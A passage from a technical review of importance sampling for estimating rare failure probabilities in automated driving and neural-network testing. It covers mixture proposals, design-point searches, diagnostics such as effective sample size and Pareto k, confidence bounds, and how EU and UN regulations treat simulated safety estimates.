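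A fourth experiment is closer to the worked example. Bai and colleagues let the random walk fail in either direction, which creates two equally likely modes, and centred the proposal on one. The estimate was 9.4 × 10⁻⁸, with an interval of ±0.6 × 10⁻⁸, about half the true value of 1.9 × 10⁻⁷. The estimator is weakly efficient by their definition.

They warn about this themselves, with an example equivalent to thresholds of 4 and −4.04, where 1,000 draws will almost surely give an estimate 46 percent too low. They consider the error arguably acceptable because the order of magnitude is right, but add that the tester cannot fix it by drawing more samples and that the field needs better diagnostics. They recommend the older criteria whenever finding all the design points is feasible.

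Even the estimate's order of magnitude is reliable only if the tester has found the most likely failure mode. If a system fails above 5 or below −4 and the search finds only the failures above 5, the estimate will be more than 100 times too low.

### Defensive mixtures

A defensive mixture draws a fixed share ε of the cases from the nominal distribution f and the rest from a proposal q built around known failures:

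g(x) = εf(x) + (1 − ε)q(x).

Because g is at least εf, the weight f/g is at most 1/ε. The second moment is then at most p/ε, so the mixture requires at most about 1/ε times as many runs as plain Monte Carlo, however badly the tester chose q.

This prevents enormous weights but does little to find the missing mode. With ε = 0.1 in the worked example, about 1,000 of the 10,000 draws come from the nominal distribution, and there is a 98.7 percent chance that none of them falls below −4.2, so the estimate is usually still 30 percent too low. If one does fall there, it has weight 10 and raises the estimate to about 0.001, or 23 times p. Reaching a true relative error of 10 percent takes 6.6 million draws, three times as many as plain Monte Carlo.

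The nominal draws limit the probability of undiscovered failure modes. If 1,000 of them contain no failure outside the known region, the tester can be 95 percent confident that such failures have a total probability below 0.3 percent. For εn nominal draws, the limit is about 3/(εn), and modes rarer than that remain possible. Lowering the limit to a tenth of p in the worked example would take about 670,000 nominal draws.

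The bound of 1/ε applies to a whole simulated run only if the tester chooses between f and q once per run. If the simulator chooses again at every step, as in the highway tests of Feng and colleagues, the bounds for each step multiply, so with ε = 0.5 a run with twenty altered steps can have a weight of up to about a million. The bound also disappears if ε shrinks to zero. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* shrinks its heavy-tailed share to zero because keeping it would greatly reduce the effective sample size.

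### Adding modes from searches and lists

A tester can search for other modes from many starting points and give each failure found its own component in the mixture. Unnecessary components do little harm. An equal mixture of ten has a second moment at most ten times that of any one component alone, so if one component needs 451 draws by itself, the mixture needs no more than about 5,400.

The chance that a restart finds a mode depends on how many starting points lead to it, which may have little to do with the mode's probability. If 5 percent of starting points lead to a mode, 20 independent restarts all miss it with probability 36 percent, and the tester needs 59 to reduce this below 5 percent. A jump in the severity score can hide a mode by leaving few or no starting points that lead to it. Repeating only the final estimate with the same proposal does not help.

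For some systems the tester can list the ways to fail beforehand. Owen, Yury Maximov and Michael Chertkov studied this case for power grids, which fail when they exceed at least one of many known limits. Suppose the tester can calculate the probability of each such event. The sum of these probabilities, U, is at least the failure probability p, because it counts overlaps more than once. The method picks an event with probability proportional to the event's own probability, draws a case in which that event happens, and counts the number S of events that happen in that case. The estimate of p is U times the average of 1/S over the draws.

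A case in which S events happen is S times as likely to be drawn, and dividing by S corrects for this. Every contribution lies between U/J and U, so no draw can produce an absurd estimate. The relative error is at most √((J + 1/J − 2)/(4n)), however much the events overlap. In the ten-step random walk, reaching the limit is a union of ten such events, one for each step at which it can happen, so 203 draws guarantee a relative error of at most 10 percent. In the worked example the two events never overlap, so a single draw gives p exactly.

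These guarantees cover only the listed events. A power engineer can list the limits on a grid, but the developer of a driving policy has no comparable list of every situation that the policy mishandles.

### Finding every design point of a network

For a network of rectified linear units, a tester can produce the list by computation. The exact search described earlier encodes each unit, with input x and output y, as four inequalities and a variable z that must be 0 or 1:

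y ≥ x, y ≥ 0, y ≤ x + M(1 − z), y ≤ Mz.

A ReLU unit with input x and output y can be encoded using a binary variable z and the inequalities y ≥ x, y ≥ 0, y ≤ x + M(1 − z) and y ≤ Mz, where M is larger than any value |x| can reach. If z is 1, the inequalities force y to equal x, and if z is 0, they force y to be 0. Encoding every unit this way turns the network into a set of linear constraints, so a solver can prove when every failure lies beyond the tangent plane at one or more of the design points.

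The computation needed to find design points limits this method to small networks. For the digit classifier, which had only 40 hidden units, Bai and colleagues needed a week to find the first 100 points and then stopped. Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022) also stopped at 100, after 72 hours, when testing a traffic-sign classifier in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*. They searched for the points using a smaller network trained to predict the classifier's errors, then ran the real classifier on the final draws. Their estimate was within 2 percent of the plain Monte Carlo value of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ and took 43 times fewer draws.

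If the search stops before it finishes, the proposal misses some failures. The solver returns points in order of increasing distance from the origin, so the missed failures are at least as far away as the last point found, at distance β. With two inputs, their total probability is therefore at most exp(−β²/2). With 784 inputs, β gives no useful limit because ordinary draws already lie about 28 from the origin.

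A finished search covers only the network that the tester encoded, not the simulator around a neural controller. If the network is a surrogate for the real system, the search can prove that the surrogate has no other failures, but the real system may still have some. The search can also miss real failures if M is too small.

### Learned outer approximations

Arief and colleagues (2021) estimate the probability of a larger region that contains every failure, which gives an upper bound on p without requiring them to learn the failure region exactly. To construct the larger region, they assume orthogonal monotonicity, meaning that if a case fails, any case at least as extreme in every input also fails. Under this assumption, a safe test result shows that all milder cases are safe too. For example, with two inputs measured from zero, a safe result at (2, 3) means that every point in the rectangle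 between (2, 3) and the origin is safe.

In the first stage, the tester runs the system on cases from any sampling method and combines the boxes cleared by the safe cases. Everything outside these boxes counts as a possible failure. Using the boxes directly would create a jagged boundary with thousands of design points, so the tester trains a neural network to separate failures from safe cases. The tester then adjusts the network's threshold until the region it labels safe lies entirely inside the boxes. In the second stage, the tester uses integer programming to find all the design points of the network's failure region, and estimates the region's probability with samples from a mixture centred on those points. The network labels these samples, so this stage needs no simulator runs.

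The bound is loose when no safe test lies close to the failure region. If a system fails only above 4 and the most extreme safe test was at 3.6, the bound is 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, five times p. A safe test at 3.9 reduces it to 1.5 times p. In the worked example, a tester who had tried only positive inputs would have no safe result below zero, so the method would count every negative input as a failure and give a bound above 0.5, which would make it obvious that tests were missing.

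On a ten-step random walk, the bounds were up to 2.5 times the true value. Arief and colleagues also tested a car following another car whose driver changed the throttle at random 15 times in a minute. The neural network had 42 design points, compared with 5,644 for the raw boxes, and gave a much tighter bound. Plain Monte Carlo found no crashes, so there was no reference value for the bounds. In the 2022 tests, the bounds were 5 times the target for a driving controller and 14 times for the traffic signs. Collecting the first-stage cases in rounds, near the design points found so far, reduced the traffic-sign bound to 9.5 times the target but roughly doubled the computing time.

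The guarantee fails if the system is not monotone. There is no reason to expect monotonicity under image noise, so the bound for the traffic signs was not guaranteed to be above the target. For the car-following test, the evidence for monotonicity consists of plots that vary two of the first five inputs at a time and hold the others fixed. These plots cannot rule out an exception elsewhere among the 15 inputs, such as a policy that brakes for a very close cut-in but misses one slightly further ahead.

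An exception can make the upper bound too low. Suppose the system that fails above 4 also fails between 1.000 and 1.001. After a safe test at 3.9, the method would treat all lower values as safe, including that interval, and report an upper bound of 4.8 × 10⁻⁵. The true failure probability is 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, nearly six times that bound.

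## Checking the estimate and reporting its uncertainty

Most of the usual checks use only the list of failures from the final draws and their weights. Suppose 1,000 draws produce 100 failures, of which 99 have weight 0.0001 and one has weight 0.01. The weights add up to 0.0199, so the estimate is 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, and about half of it comes from the single draw with weight 0.01. The standard error of the estimate (its standard deviation, estimated from the same draws) is 1.0 × 10⁻⁵, so the relative error is 50 percent.

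If that draw had been safe, the run would have given 0.99 × 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of 0.09 × 10⁻⁵, which is half the value with about a tenth of the standard error. Suppose the proposal produces a heavy failure once in 1,000 draws on average, so the true probability is 2.0 × 10⁻⁵. Then 37 percent of runs of this size contain no heavy failure. Those runs have the smallest standard errors, yet they all give about half the true value.

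### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the 100 failures in the example, it is 0.0199²/0.000101, or 3.9, so they are equivalent to about four equally weighted failures. Without the heavy draw, it would be 99.

Over failures, this number is the relative error in another form. For n draws,

(relative error)² = 1/(effective sample size) − 1/n.

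It makes a bad sample easier to recognise, but it can't warn of anything that the standard error has missed.

Most software computes the effective sample size over all draws, which doesn't measure the accuracy of the failure probability estimate. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, show this with a rare event and a proposal equal to the nominal distribution. Every weight is then 1, so N draws have an effective sample size of N, no matter how rare the event or how large the relative error. They suggest including the quantity of interest in the formula, which for a failure probability means using only the weights of the failures.

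The usual formula for effective sample size can also make a good proposal look bad. For the system that fails when a standard normal input exceeds 4, 10,000 draws centred on 4 give a relative error of 2 percent. Yet the effective sample size over all draws is typically only about ten, because a few safe draws far below 4 hold most of the weight. Calculated over the failures alone, it is about 1,800.

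The formula goes back to a 1992 technical report by Augustine Kong, and Elvira and colleagues estimate that thousands of publications use it. They found the last step of its derivation only in a blog post by Robert, not in any published article. They also note that the result always lies between 1 and N, so it can't show that the variance is infinite. Methods that copy high-weight cases and then reset the weights to be equal return the result to N, even if all N cases are copies of a single case.

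The weights of all draws should average 1, so they are still useful for finding mistakes in the code. If half of the proposal is the nominal distribution, no weight exceeds 2, and the average over 1,000 draws has a standard error of at most about 0.03. An average of 0.5 would mean that one of the densities is wrong.

### The largest weight, and when to stop

The largest failure accounts for 50 percent of the total weight in the opening example and 1 percent without the heavy draw. This share is easy to compute and explain, but in a single run it has the same weakness as the standard error.

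Chatterjee and Diaconis object to drawing samples until the estimated variance falls below a tolerance. They proved that for any tolerance there is a sample size by which the estimated variance will very probably have fallen below it, whatever the problem. Some problems need more samples than that, so the rule must sometimes stop too early. For a tolerance of 0.1, the sample size in the proof is about 10³⁰³, so the theorem establishes a flaw in principle but gives little indication of how often the flaw matters. They have no proof for self-normalised versions of the variance.

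The flaw also appears at ordinary sample sizes. In one example, they weighted draws from 100 tosses of a fair coin to represent a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time. With a million draws, the true standard deviation of the estimate is about 1.7 times the quantity being estimated, but the standard deviation calculated from the sample stayed fairly small throughout.

In the opening example, suppose the tester stops when the calculated relative error reaches 10 percent. If no heavy failure has appeared, this happens after about 910 draws. 40 percent of tests reach that point without one, and they estimate half the true probability. A reliable 10 percent relative error would take about 25,000 draws. Zhao and colleagues used this kind of rule for their lane changes, stopping once the confidence interval was narrow enough. A tester can avoid the problem by fixing the number of draws beforehand.

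Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest repeating the sampling many times, averaging the largest weight's share of the total, and accepting the sample size if that average is below a threshold such as 0.01. In the opening example, the average is 0.27 when safe draws are given weight zero, far above that threshold. Computing the average over failures in this way takes another 1,000 simulator runs per repetition, whereas computing it over all draws requires only the densities.

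They proved that a small average share is necessary for an accurate estimate, but their counterexample shows that it isn't always sufficient. In terms of failures, suppose every draw fails and half of p comes from one case that the proposal draws once in a million. With 1,000 draws, the average share is about 0.002, well under the threshold, but the estimate is half of p in 99.9 percent of samples.

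### The tail of the weights

Another approach is to use the large weights in the sample to judge how much larger the unseen ones might be. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest weights. The number of weights used is a fifth of the draws or three times the square root of their number, whichever is smaller, which gives 94 weights for 1,000 draws. A larger value of the fitted shape parameter k means a heavier tail. The variance is finite if k is below 0.5, and the mean if k is below 1.

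The opening example has too many identical weights for such a fit, but a crash caused by a long delay is a suitable example. Suppose the delay is exponentially distributed with mean one second, and the car crashes if it exceeds 10.36 seconds, which has probability 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. The zero-variance proposal draws delays equal to 10.36 seconds plus an exponentially distributed excess with mean one second. If the tester uses a mean excess of m seconds instead, with m below 1, the weights have an exact Pareto tail with k = 1 − m.

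| Mean excess in the proposal | k | Draws required by the rule | Share of p beyond the longest of 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.50 | 100 | 3% |
| 0.33 s | 0.67 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.25 s | 0.75 | 10,000 | 16% |
| 0.2 s | 0.80 | 100,000 | 23% |
| 0.1 s | 0.90 | 10¹⁰ | 48% |

Every draw is a failure in all five rows. The third column gives the minimum sample size under Vehtari and colleagues' rule of thumb, 10 to the power 1/(1 − k). By this rule, n draws are enough only if the estimated k is below 1 − 1/log₁₀(n), which is 0.5 for 100 draws and 0.67 for 1,000. They also set an upper limit of 0.7 for any sample size, because the error estimate is unreliable above it. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) applies the same limits and advises against trusting results when k exceeds them. Even at k = 0.7, halving the error takes about ten times as many draws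 instead of the usual four.

These limits apply to a smoothed estimate, in which the fitted distribution's expected values replace the largest weights. Without smoothing, the estimate needs more draws when k is above 0.5. The statistical software project Stan provides functions that compute the estimated k, the threshold and the minimum sample size for any average.

For rare failures, the tester should fit the tail to the failures' weights alone. In an earlier version of the paper, Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015) recommended a formula for quantities that can be zero, but it keeps the safe draws in the fit. With that formula, 10,000 draws centred on 4 would give a k above 1 because of safe draws far below 4. Fitting the tail to the failures alone gives a k below zero, as it should for an estimate accurate to 2 percent.

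The estimated k can reveal problems even when the weights are bounded. Vehtari and colleagues took 10,000 draws from a heavy-tailed proposal for a normal distribution with up to 1,024 inputs. The weights had finite variance, but their bound for 1,024 inputs was about 2 × 10⁷⁷, far above any sampled weight. By 128 inputs, only a few draws had appreciable weight, and the rising k indicated this.

A low k is much weaker evidence than a high one. In the earlier example where a system fails above 4 or below −4.2, the failures sampled by a proposal centred on 4 have weights no greater than exp(−8), so k is below zero, yet the estimate is 30 percent too low because it misses the failures below −4.2. Vehtari and colleagues acknowledge that one could construct a case in which the tail looks thin in most samples but is really thick, but they report never observing this in their simulations or applications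 except in very small samples. A tester who builds a proposal around known failures is much more likely to encounter it, because any undiscovered failure mode produces this pattern.

### Independent runs and an overlap check

Repeating the whole procedure, including the search and the fitting, shows whether the standard error matches the real spread of the estimates. Ten runs of the opening example would give values near 1, 2 and 3 × 10⁻⁵, and the runs near 1 × 10⁻⁵ would have standard errors far smaller than the gaps between these values. The tester should average all ten runs, because dropping the highest as an outlier would discard the heavy failures and bias the result downward.

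Repetition also helps when only some fits find a failure mode, but not when nearly all of them make the same mistake. The improved cross-entropy method, for example, tended to miss the third of three failure modes.

An overlap check compares importance sampling with plain Monte Carlo at a milder threshold, where plain runs produce enough events to count. In the example with two failure regions, the tester might halve both thresholds and estimate how often the input is above 2 or below −2.1. Ten thousand plain draws should contain about 406 such cases, which gives an estimate of 4.1 percent with a 95 percent interval of about 3.7 to 4.5 percent. Ten thousand draws centred on 4 give only 2.3 percent, because none of them falls below −2.1, yet their calculated relative error is 4 percent. The disagreement shows that the importance sampler misses a failure region, which none of the weight-based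 checks could detect.

For the plain estimate, *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (2023) finds that the exact binomial interval is wider than necessary but always has at least its stated coverage. It is a sensible choice here because an interval that is too narrow would raise false alarms.

The check relies on failure modes also producing near misses. Suppose a camera fault causes a crash once in 100,000 runs, and every run without the fault stays far from danger. Ten thousand plain runs would miss the fault about 90% of the time, and the two estimates would agree at the milder threshold. Agreement there also can't show whether the estimate accounts for a failure mode that causes a negligible share of near misses but most crashes.

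### Confidence intervals

The usual 95 percent interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) warns that a poor proposal may compromise both the estimate and this interval. In the opening example, the interval contains the true value in only about 63 percent of runs, because it excludes that value whenever a run has no heavy failure.

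The bootstrap repeatedly draws 1,000 samples with replacement from the observed 1,000 and takes the range of the resulting estimates. It needs no further simulator runs and allows a lopsided interval, which suits these weights better. But a heavy failure missing from the original sample is missing from every resample, so the interval's coverage is at most 63 percent here.

| Method | Interval with the heavy draw | Interval without it |
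|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.02 to 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.8 to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Bootstrap | 0.9 to 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.8 to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Truncated weights | 0.8 to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.8 to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Hoeffding bound, maximum weight 2 | up to 8.6% | up to 8.6% |
| Empirical Bernstein bound, maximum weight 2 | up to 1.7% | up to 1.7% |

Truncation caps the weights to stop single draws from dominating the estimate. In 2008, Edward Ionides proposed a cap equal to the average weight times the square root of the number of draws. In the opening example, applying this rule to the failures' contributions, with safe draws counted as zero, gives a cap of 0.00063. The heavy weight falls from 0.01 to that value, and the estimate becomes 1.05 × 10⁻⁵ with a relative error of 11 percent. The tester would have got almost the same misleading answer without the heavy draw. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry found that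 truncation biases both the estimate and its calculated error. Pareto smoothing reduces this bias because it spreads the largest weights along the fitted tail instead of cutting them all to one value.

When estimating a failure probability p, capping the weights can only make the system look safer. The expected value of the capped estimate can't exceed p, so if the tester fixes the cap beforehand, a lower confidence limit for that expected value is also a valid lower limit for p. This limit can show that a system fails too often, but not that it is safe enough.

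The last two rows of the table use a known upper bound on the weights, such as the bound of 2 from drawing half the cases from the nominal distribution. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of n values between 0 and b lies within b√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of its expected value with probability at least 1 − δ. This margin doesn't account for how small most of the weights are, so the resulting limit is thousands of times the estimate. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015), a paper on evaluating one decision policy from data collected under another, reports that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic and that practitioners use normal approximations instead.

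The weight limit in the Bernstein formula must come from the proposal rather than from the sample. Suppose the opening example had not included its heavy draw, and the tester had used the largest observed weight, 0.0001, as the limit. The formula would then have given an upper bound of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, which is below the true value.

### The guarantee for viable initial sets

Dietrich and colleagues derived the Bernstein bound in the table for their work on starting conditions that a controller can handle safely. They fix the proposal, draw N new cases from it, and state that with probability at least 1 − β,

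p ≤ Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)).

Z is the estimate, W is the maximum weight, and V is the sample variance of the contributions, with safe cases counted as zero. The bound needs no normal approximation, and it holds even if the proposal has missed a failure mode, because W limits how much a single unseen failure could add. Hoeffding's bound also holds in that case, but its limit is about five times as high in the opening example.

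The protection in the Bernstein bound comes from its last term, which doesn't shrink when the proposal improves. At 95 percent confidence with W = 2, this term is about 17/N, whereas N plain simulations with no failures give an upper limit of 3/N. Plain sampling therefore gives the smaller upper limit when failures are too rare to appear in N plain runs. Even with a perfect proposal, the Bernstein bound is tighter only when N is large enough for plain sampling to find about 90 failures, which means nine million runs for p = 10⁻⁵. Giving the nominal distribution 90 percent of the draws lowers W to 1.1, but N must still be large enough for plain sampling to find more than 20 failures.

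Their experiments stay on the favourable side of this line. The braking example fails in 0.85 percent of cases, and a quadrotor that must stay within a range of heights fails in about 1.4 percent. For the quadrotor, they used a million draws and allowed a one-in-a-million chance that the bound is wrong. Importance sampling gave an upper bound of 0.0138 and plain sampling gave 0.0143, against a reference value of 0.0137. A million plain draws would contain about 13,700 failures, so neither experiment shows that the method can certify a bound on the probability of a rare failure.

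In the braking test, the gap between the bound and the true value shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, compared with 1/√N for plain sampling. Dietrich and colleagues correctly describe this as faster convergence, but it also means that the last term still accounted for most of the gap.

### What a report should state

A reader who gets only an estimate and an interval can't tell the two versions of the opening example apart. To judge the result, the reader needs the following:

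- The failure test, the version of the system, and the nominal distribution with the data behind it.
- The proposal's density, how the tester fitted it, and whether the final draws were new ones made after the fitting had ended.
- The number of final draws and failures, and separately the number of simulator runs spent on searching, fitting and training surrogates.
- The rule for stopping, and whether the tester chose it before seeing any results.
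- The estimate from the original weights, with its standard error. Any truncated or smoothed estimate should appear beside it, with the cap or the fitted k.
- The effective sample size over failures, the share of the largest weight, and a list of the ten or so largest weights with the cases they belong to.
- The results of all independent repetitions, including outliers, and whether each one repeated the fitting.
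- Both estimates from the overlap check, with their intervals and the milder threshold.
- The known failure modes, how the tester searched for them, how much each contributes to the estimate, and how many nominal draws contained no failure of any other kind.
- The method behind the interval and, if it relies on a maximum weight, where that maximum comes from.
- The failing cases themselves with their densities, so that someone with a different model of normal use can recompute the weights.

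## Whether safety standards for automated driving accept such estimates

A manufacturer could submit such a report as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. As of December 2026, the main standards and regulations for automated driving neither require nor forbid importance sampling. They accept simulation alongside physical tests, call for the developer to show that the simulator is credible, and leave most of the statistics to the developer.

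### Numerical risk targets

Among the regulators, only the EU suggests a figure. A footnote in Regulation 2022/1426, which sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion, based on accident data for cars, trucks, buses and coaches. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

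At an average of 30 miles per hour, the criterion amounts to one death per 300 million miles. A manufacturer would need to drive about 900 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence, by driving alone, that a vehicle meets it. Guidance from the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, notes that the figure reflects overall accident data and not the performance of careful, competent drivers, which the regulation also says should be considered where data exist. The road-safety group ETSC has called for criteria stricter than the current accident rate for the same service or area. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added requirements for automated valet parking to the rules in March but left the criterion and the simulation rules unchanged.

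The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also works for countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. Governments have six months to object to it, according to a United Nations notice (2026), and that period cannot end before late January 2027.

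Both rely less on pass marks than on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service, according to session reports in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), part of GlobalAutoRegs' database of regulatory documents. The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. A British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) would have manufacturers explain how they apply this benchmark and would allow more than one approach.

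Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses nearly the same benchmark but sets no number, leaving the detail to a later statement of safety principles. The United States has no federal approval step or risk target for driving software. In January 2026 its road-safety agency, NHTSA, asked for comments on the draft global regulation in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, with comments open until July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists planned chapters on safety cases and on "advanced testing methodologies."

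Three voluntary standards also leave the numerical risk threshold to the developer. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise without a component failing, such as low sun dazzling a camera, and lets developers set their own acceptance criteria for the remaining risk. ISO 34502 provides a framework for choosing motorway test scenarios and focuses on reasonably foreseeable and preventable crashes. The American standard UL 4600 describes what a safety case should cover but sets no threshold for passing.

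### Weighted scenarios in the EU guidance

Neither the EU regulation nor the JRC's guidance on risk thresholds mentions importance sampling, but one of the three approaches the guidance accepts is similar. The manufacturer simulates all the ordinary and critical scenarios it has derived, includes models of weaknesses such as sensor noise, and weights each scenario by how often it occurs. In an invented example with three scenario types, each type gets a third of the tests.

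| Scenario | Occurrences per hour | Crash probability per occurrence | Crashes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking ahead | 0.5 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Close cut-in | 0.02 | 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Pedestrian stepping out | 0.001 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

The total is 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per hour. Testing pedestrians as often as hard braking and then correcting for it is importance sampling over scenario types. Within a scenario, the guidance has manufacturers take the distribution of parameters, such as the gap in a cut-in, from recorded data. It does not discuss shifting that distribution and reweighting. But the guidance is voluntary and allows equivalent methods, so a manufacturer could propose and defend a shifted distribution. For more on sampling, the JRC refers readers to an annex of ISO 21448 that is informative, meaning it imposes no requirements.

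The second approach replays complete recorded trips with the new software and counts the collisions that would have happened. This is plain Monte Carlo with real traffic, so it needs a very large number of trips to estimate the rate of rare collisions.

The third uses only real driving and splits a failure into parts that are easier to measure. If their misses are independent, a camera that misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and a radar that misses one in 1,000 will both miss the same pedestrian once in ten million encounters. But if fog causes 1 percent of the camera's misses and always blinds the radar too, both will miss the same pedestrian 11 times as often. The JRC therefore asks manufacturers to use the system's architecture to show that the misses are independent. Importance sampling does not require independence if the simulator models the fog.

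The regulation requires the manufacturer to show that the vehicle does not increase risk, either overall or in any safety-relevant scenario. The requirement for each scenario makes importance sampling harder to use, because a proposal designed for the overall failure probability draws few samples from scenarios that contribute little to it. Even the zero-variance proposal, which gives the overall probability from one draw, needs about 9,900 draws to estimate, with a relative error of 10 percent, the failure probability for a scenario that accounts for 1 percent of failures. A manufacturer would do better to fit a separate proposal for each scenario.

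### Showing that a simulator is credible

EU manufacturers may use simulation, especially for scenarios that are hard to stage on a track or road. But approval cannot rest on simulation alone, and the authority must conduct or witness physical tests that range from lane keeping to cut-ins. The global regulation also combines virtual, track and real-world testing, and UN News (2026) reports that virtual tools must meet strict credibility criteria.

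The EU rules set out how a manufacturer shows that its simulator is credible. The manufacturer documents every version of the simulator, the data behind it and the competence of the people who use it. It checks the code, estimates numerical errors and identifies which parameters affect the results most. It then compares simulated and real behaviour, such as vehicle positions or the moment braking starts. For random models, it must state the variance and be able to repeat runs exactly. Finally, it works out how uncertainty in the models' inputs, parameters and structure affects the result, and adds a safety margin if necessary.

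That last step matters most for a rare-failure estimate. In the earlier lane-change example, two traffic models that fitted ordinary driving almost equally well gave crash rates a factor of nine apart. A manufacturer who followed the EU rules properly would report both rates. But the rules are much more specific about whether simulated braking matches real braking than about whether close cut-ins occur as often as the traffic model predicts. They call for evidence to support the predicted frequencies, such as recordings and accident data, but don't specify how accurate those frequencies have to be.

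Physical comparisons also tend to cover situations that a test track can reproduce safely, while importance sampling uses most runs to simulate violent and unusual ones. If the simulator's tyre model is inaccurate in extreme swerves, the cross-entropy method may learn to produce them.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), UN experts expect to vote on a guidance document in March 2027, but a subgroup could not agree on further advice about criticality. Britain and the European Commission have proposed letting virtual tests replace physical ones in other UN vehicle rules. A workshop on the idea left credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins unresolved, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A forthcoming ISO standard covers how to assess a complete virtual test environment, but not how to validate individual sensor or vehicle models.

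### Fleet mileage as a check

Waymo, which runs a large driverless taxi service in the United States, has used simulation in its published safety evidence. In 2020 it reported 47 contacts between its cars and other road users or objects in Arizona. Eighteen actually happened, and the other 29 occurred in simulations of what would have happened if a safety driver had not taken over. In 2021 it reported running its software through reconstructions of 72 fatal crashes. Neither study used importance sampling to estimate a crash rate. The estimates described earlier for OpenPilot and Autoware came from outside researchers.

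Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. The table shows how precisely we can estimate the rates of more and less rare events from that many miles, assuming each rate is constant.

| One event per | Expected events in 127 million miles | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million miles | 127 | 9% |
| 10 million miles | 12.7 | 28% |
| 100 million miles | 1.27 | 89% |
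| 300 million miles | 0.42 | 154% |

The last row corresponds to the EU's indicative criterion at 30 miles per hour. A fleet that exactly met it would have a 65 percent chance of driving 127 million miles without a death, and a fleet with three times that death rate would still have a 28 percent chance. Real mileage is therefore enough to check a simulated rate of ordinary crashes quite closely, but barely enough to check a simulated death rate.

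Near misses are more frequent than crashes, so a developer can compare them with simulation sooner. In work listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission tested this idea on recordings of human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. It scored each recording by how dangerous the driving looked. If one crash and one recording of normal driving were picked at random, the crash would rank as more dangerous about 83 percent of the time when the score used the time to collision, and about 88 percent when it used the distance to the vehicle ahead.

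The EU requires manufacturers to show every year that a vehicle's record in service is consistent with the safety performance assessed before its launch. A manufacturer whose approval relied on a simulated crash rate would therefore have to show that its fleet's actual crashes are consistent with that rate.

### The dispute over acceptance

The argument for accepting simulated estimates is that new software needs a safety judgement before it has driven far. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was at least as safe as American drivers. They concluded that test driving could not provide this evidence in time and that developers needed other methods. Fleets have since driven much further than the test cars they considered could, but each major update needs a new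 safety judgement. The JRC similarly says that simulation can produce valid collision estimates in a fraction of the time that road tests need.

Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* goes further and interprets the new UN regulation to mean that scenario coverage counts as evidence but miles driven do not. Foretellix sells scenario-testing software, so it has a commercial interest in that interpretation. Coverage is also not the same as failure probability, as the earlier comparison of two controllers showed.

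Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, who led the drafting of UL 4600, warned in 2018 that a vehicle can stay unsafe after its developers have fixed every surprise they have seen, if enough kinds of rare surprise remain. Suppose there are 10,000 hazards, and each causes a crash once in ten billion miles. Together they cause one crash per million miles. Driving 127 million miles would reveal about 127 of them, nearly all different, and fixing those would remove little more than 1 percent of the risk. Importance sampling in a simulator built from known hazards would do no better, because it cannot find a hazard that the simulator leaves out. The JRC also says that the validity of simulated results depends on an accurate and sufficiently complete set of scenarios.

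A developer can also tune the estimate, deliberately or not. Suppose a team tries 20 reasonable combinations of settings, each giving an independent, unbiased estimate with a relative error of 30 percent. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the lowest of the 20 estimates will average 44 percent of the true value. Choosing between traffic models can shift the result much further.

Tuning can be prevented, and fleet data can expose a bad traffic model if the crashes are common enough. Koopman's objection has no comparable remedy, so a simulated death rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour deserves much less trust than a simulated rate of minor collisions, even if both have the same calculated relative error.

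### What an assessor could ask for

An assessor could have the developer freeze the software, the traffic model, the proposal distribution and the number of draws. The assessor would then choose the random seeds for the final sample, so the developer could no longer pick the best of 20 results. Exact reruns, which the EU already requires, would let the assessor confirm individual failures. A proposal from the engineering body SAE, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would also let assessors request more scenarios and test evidence from the manufacturer.

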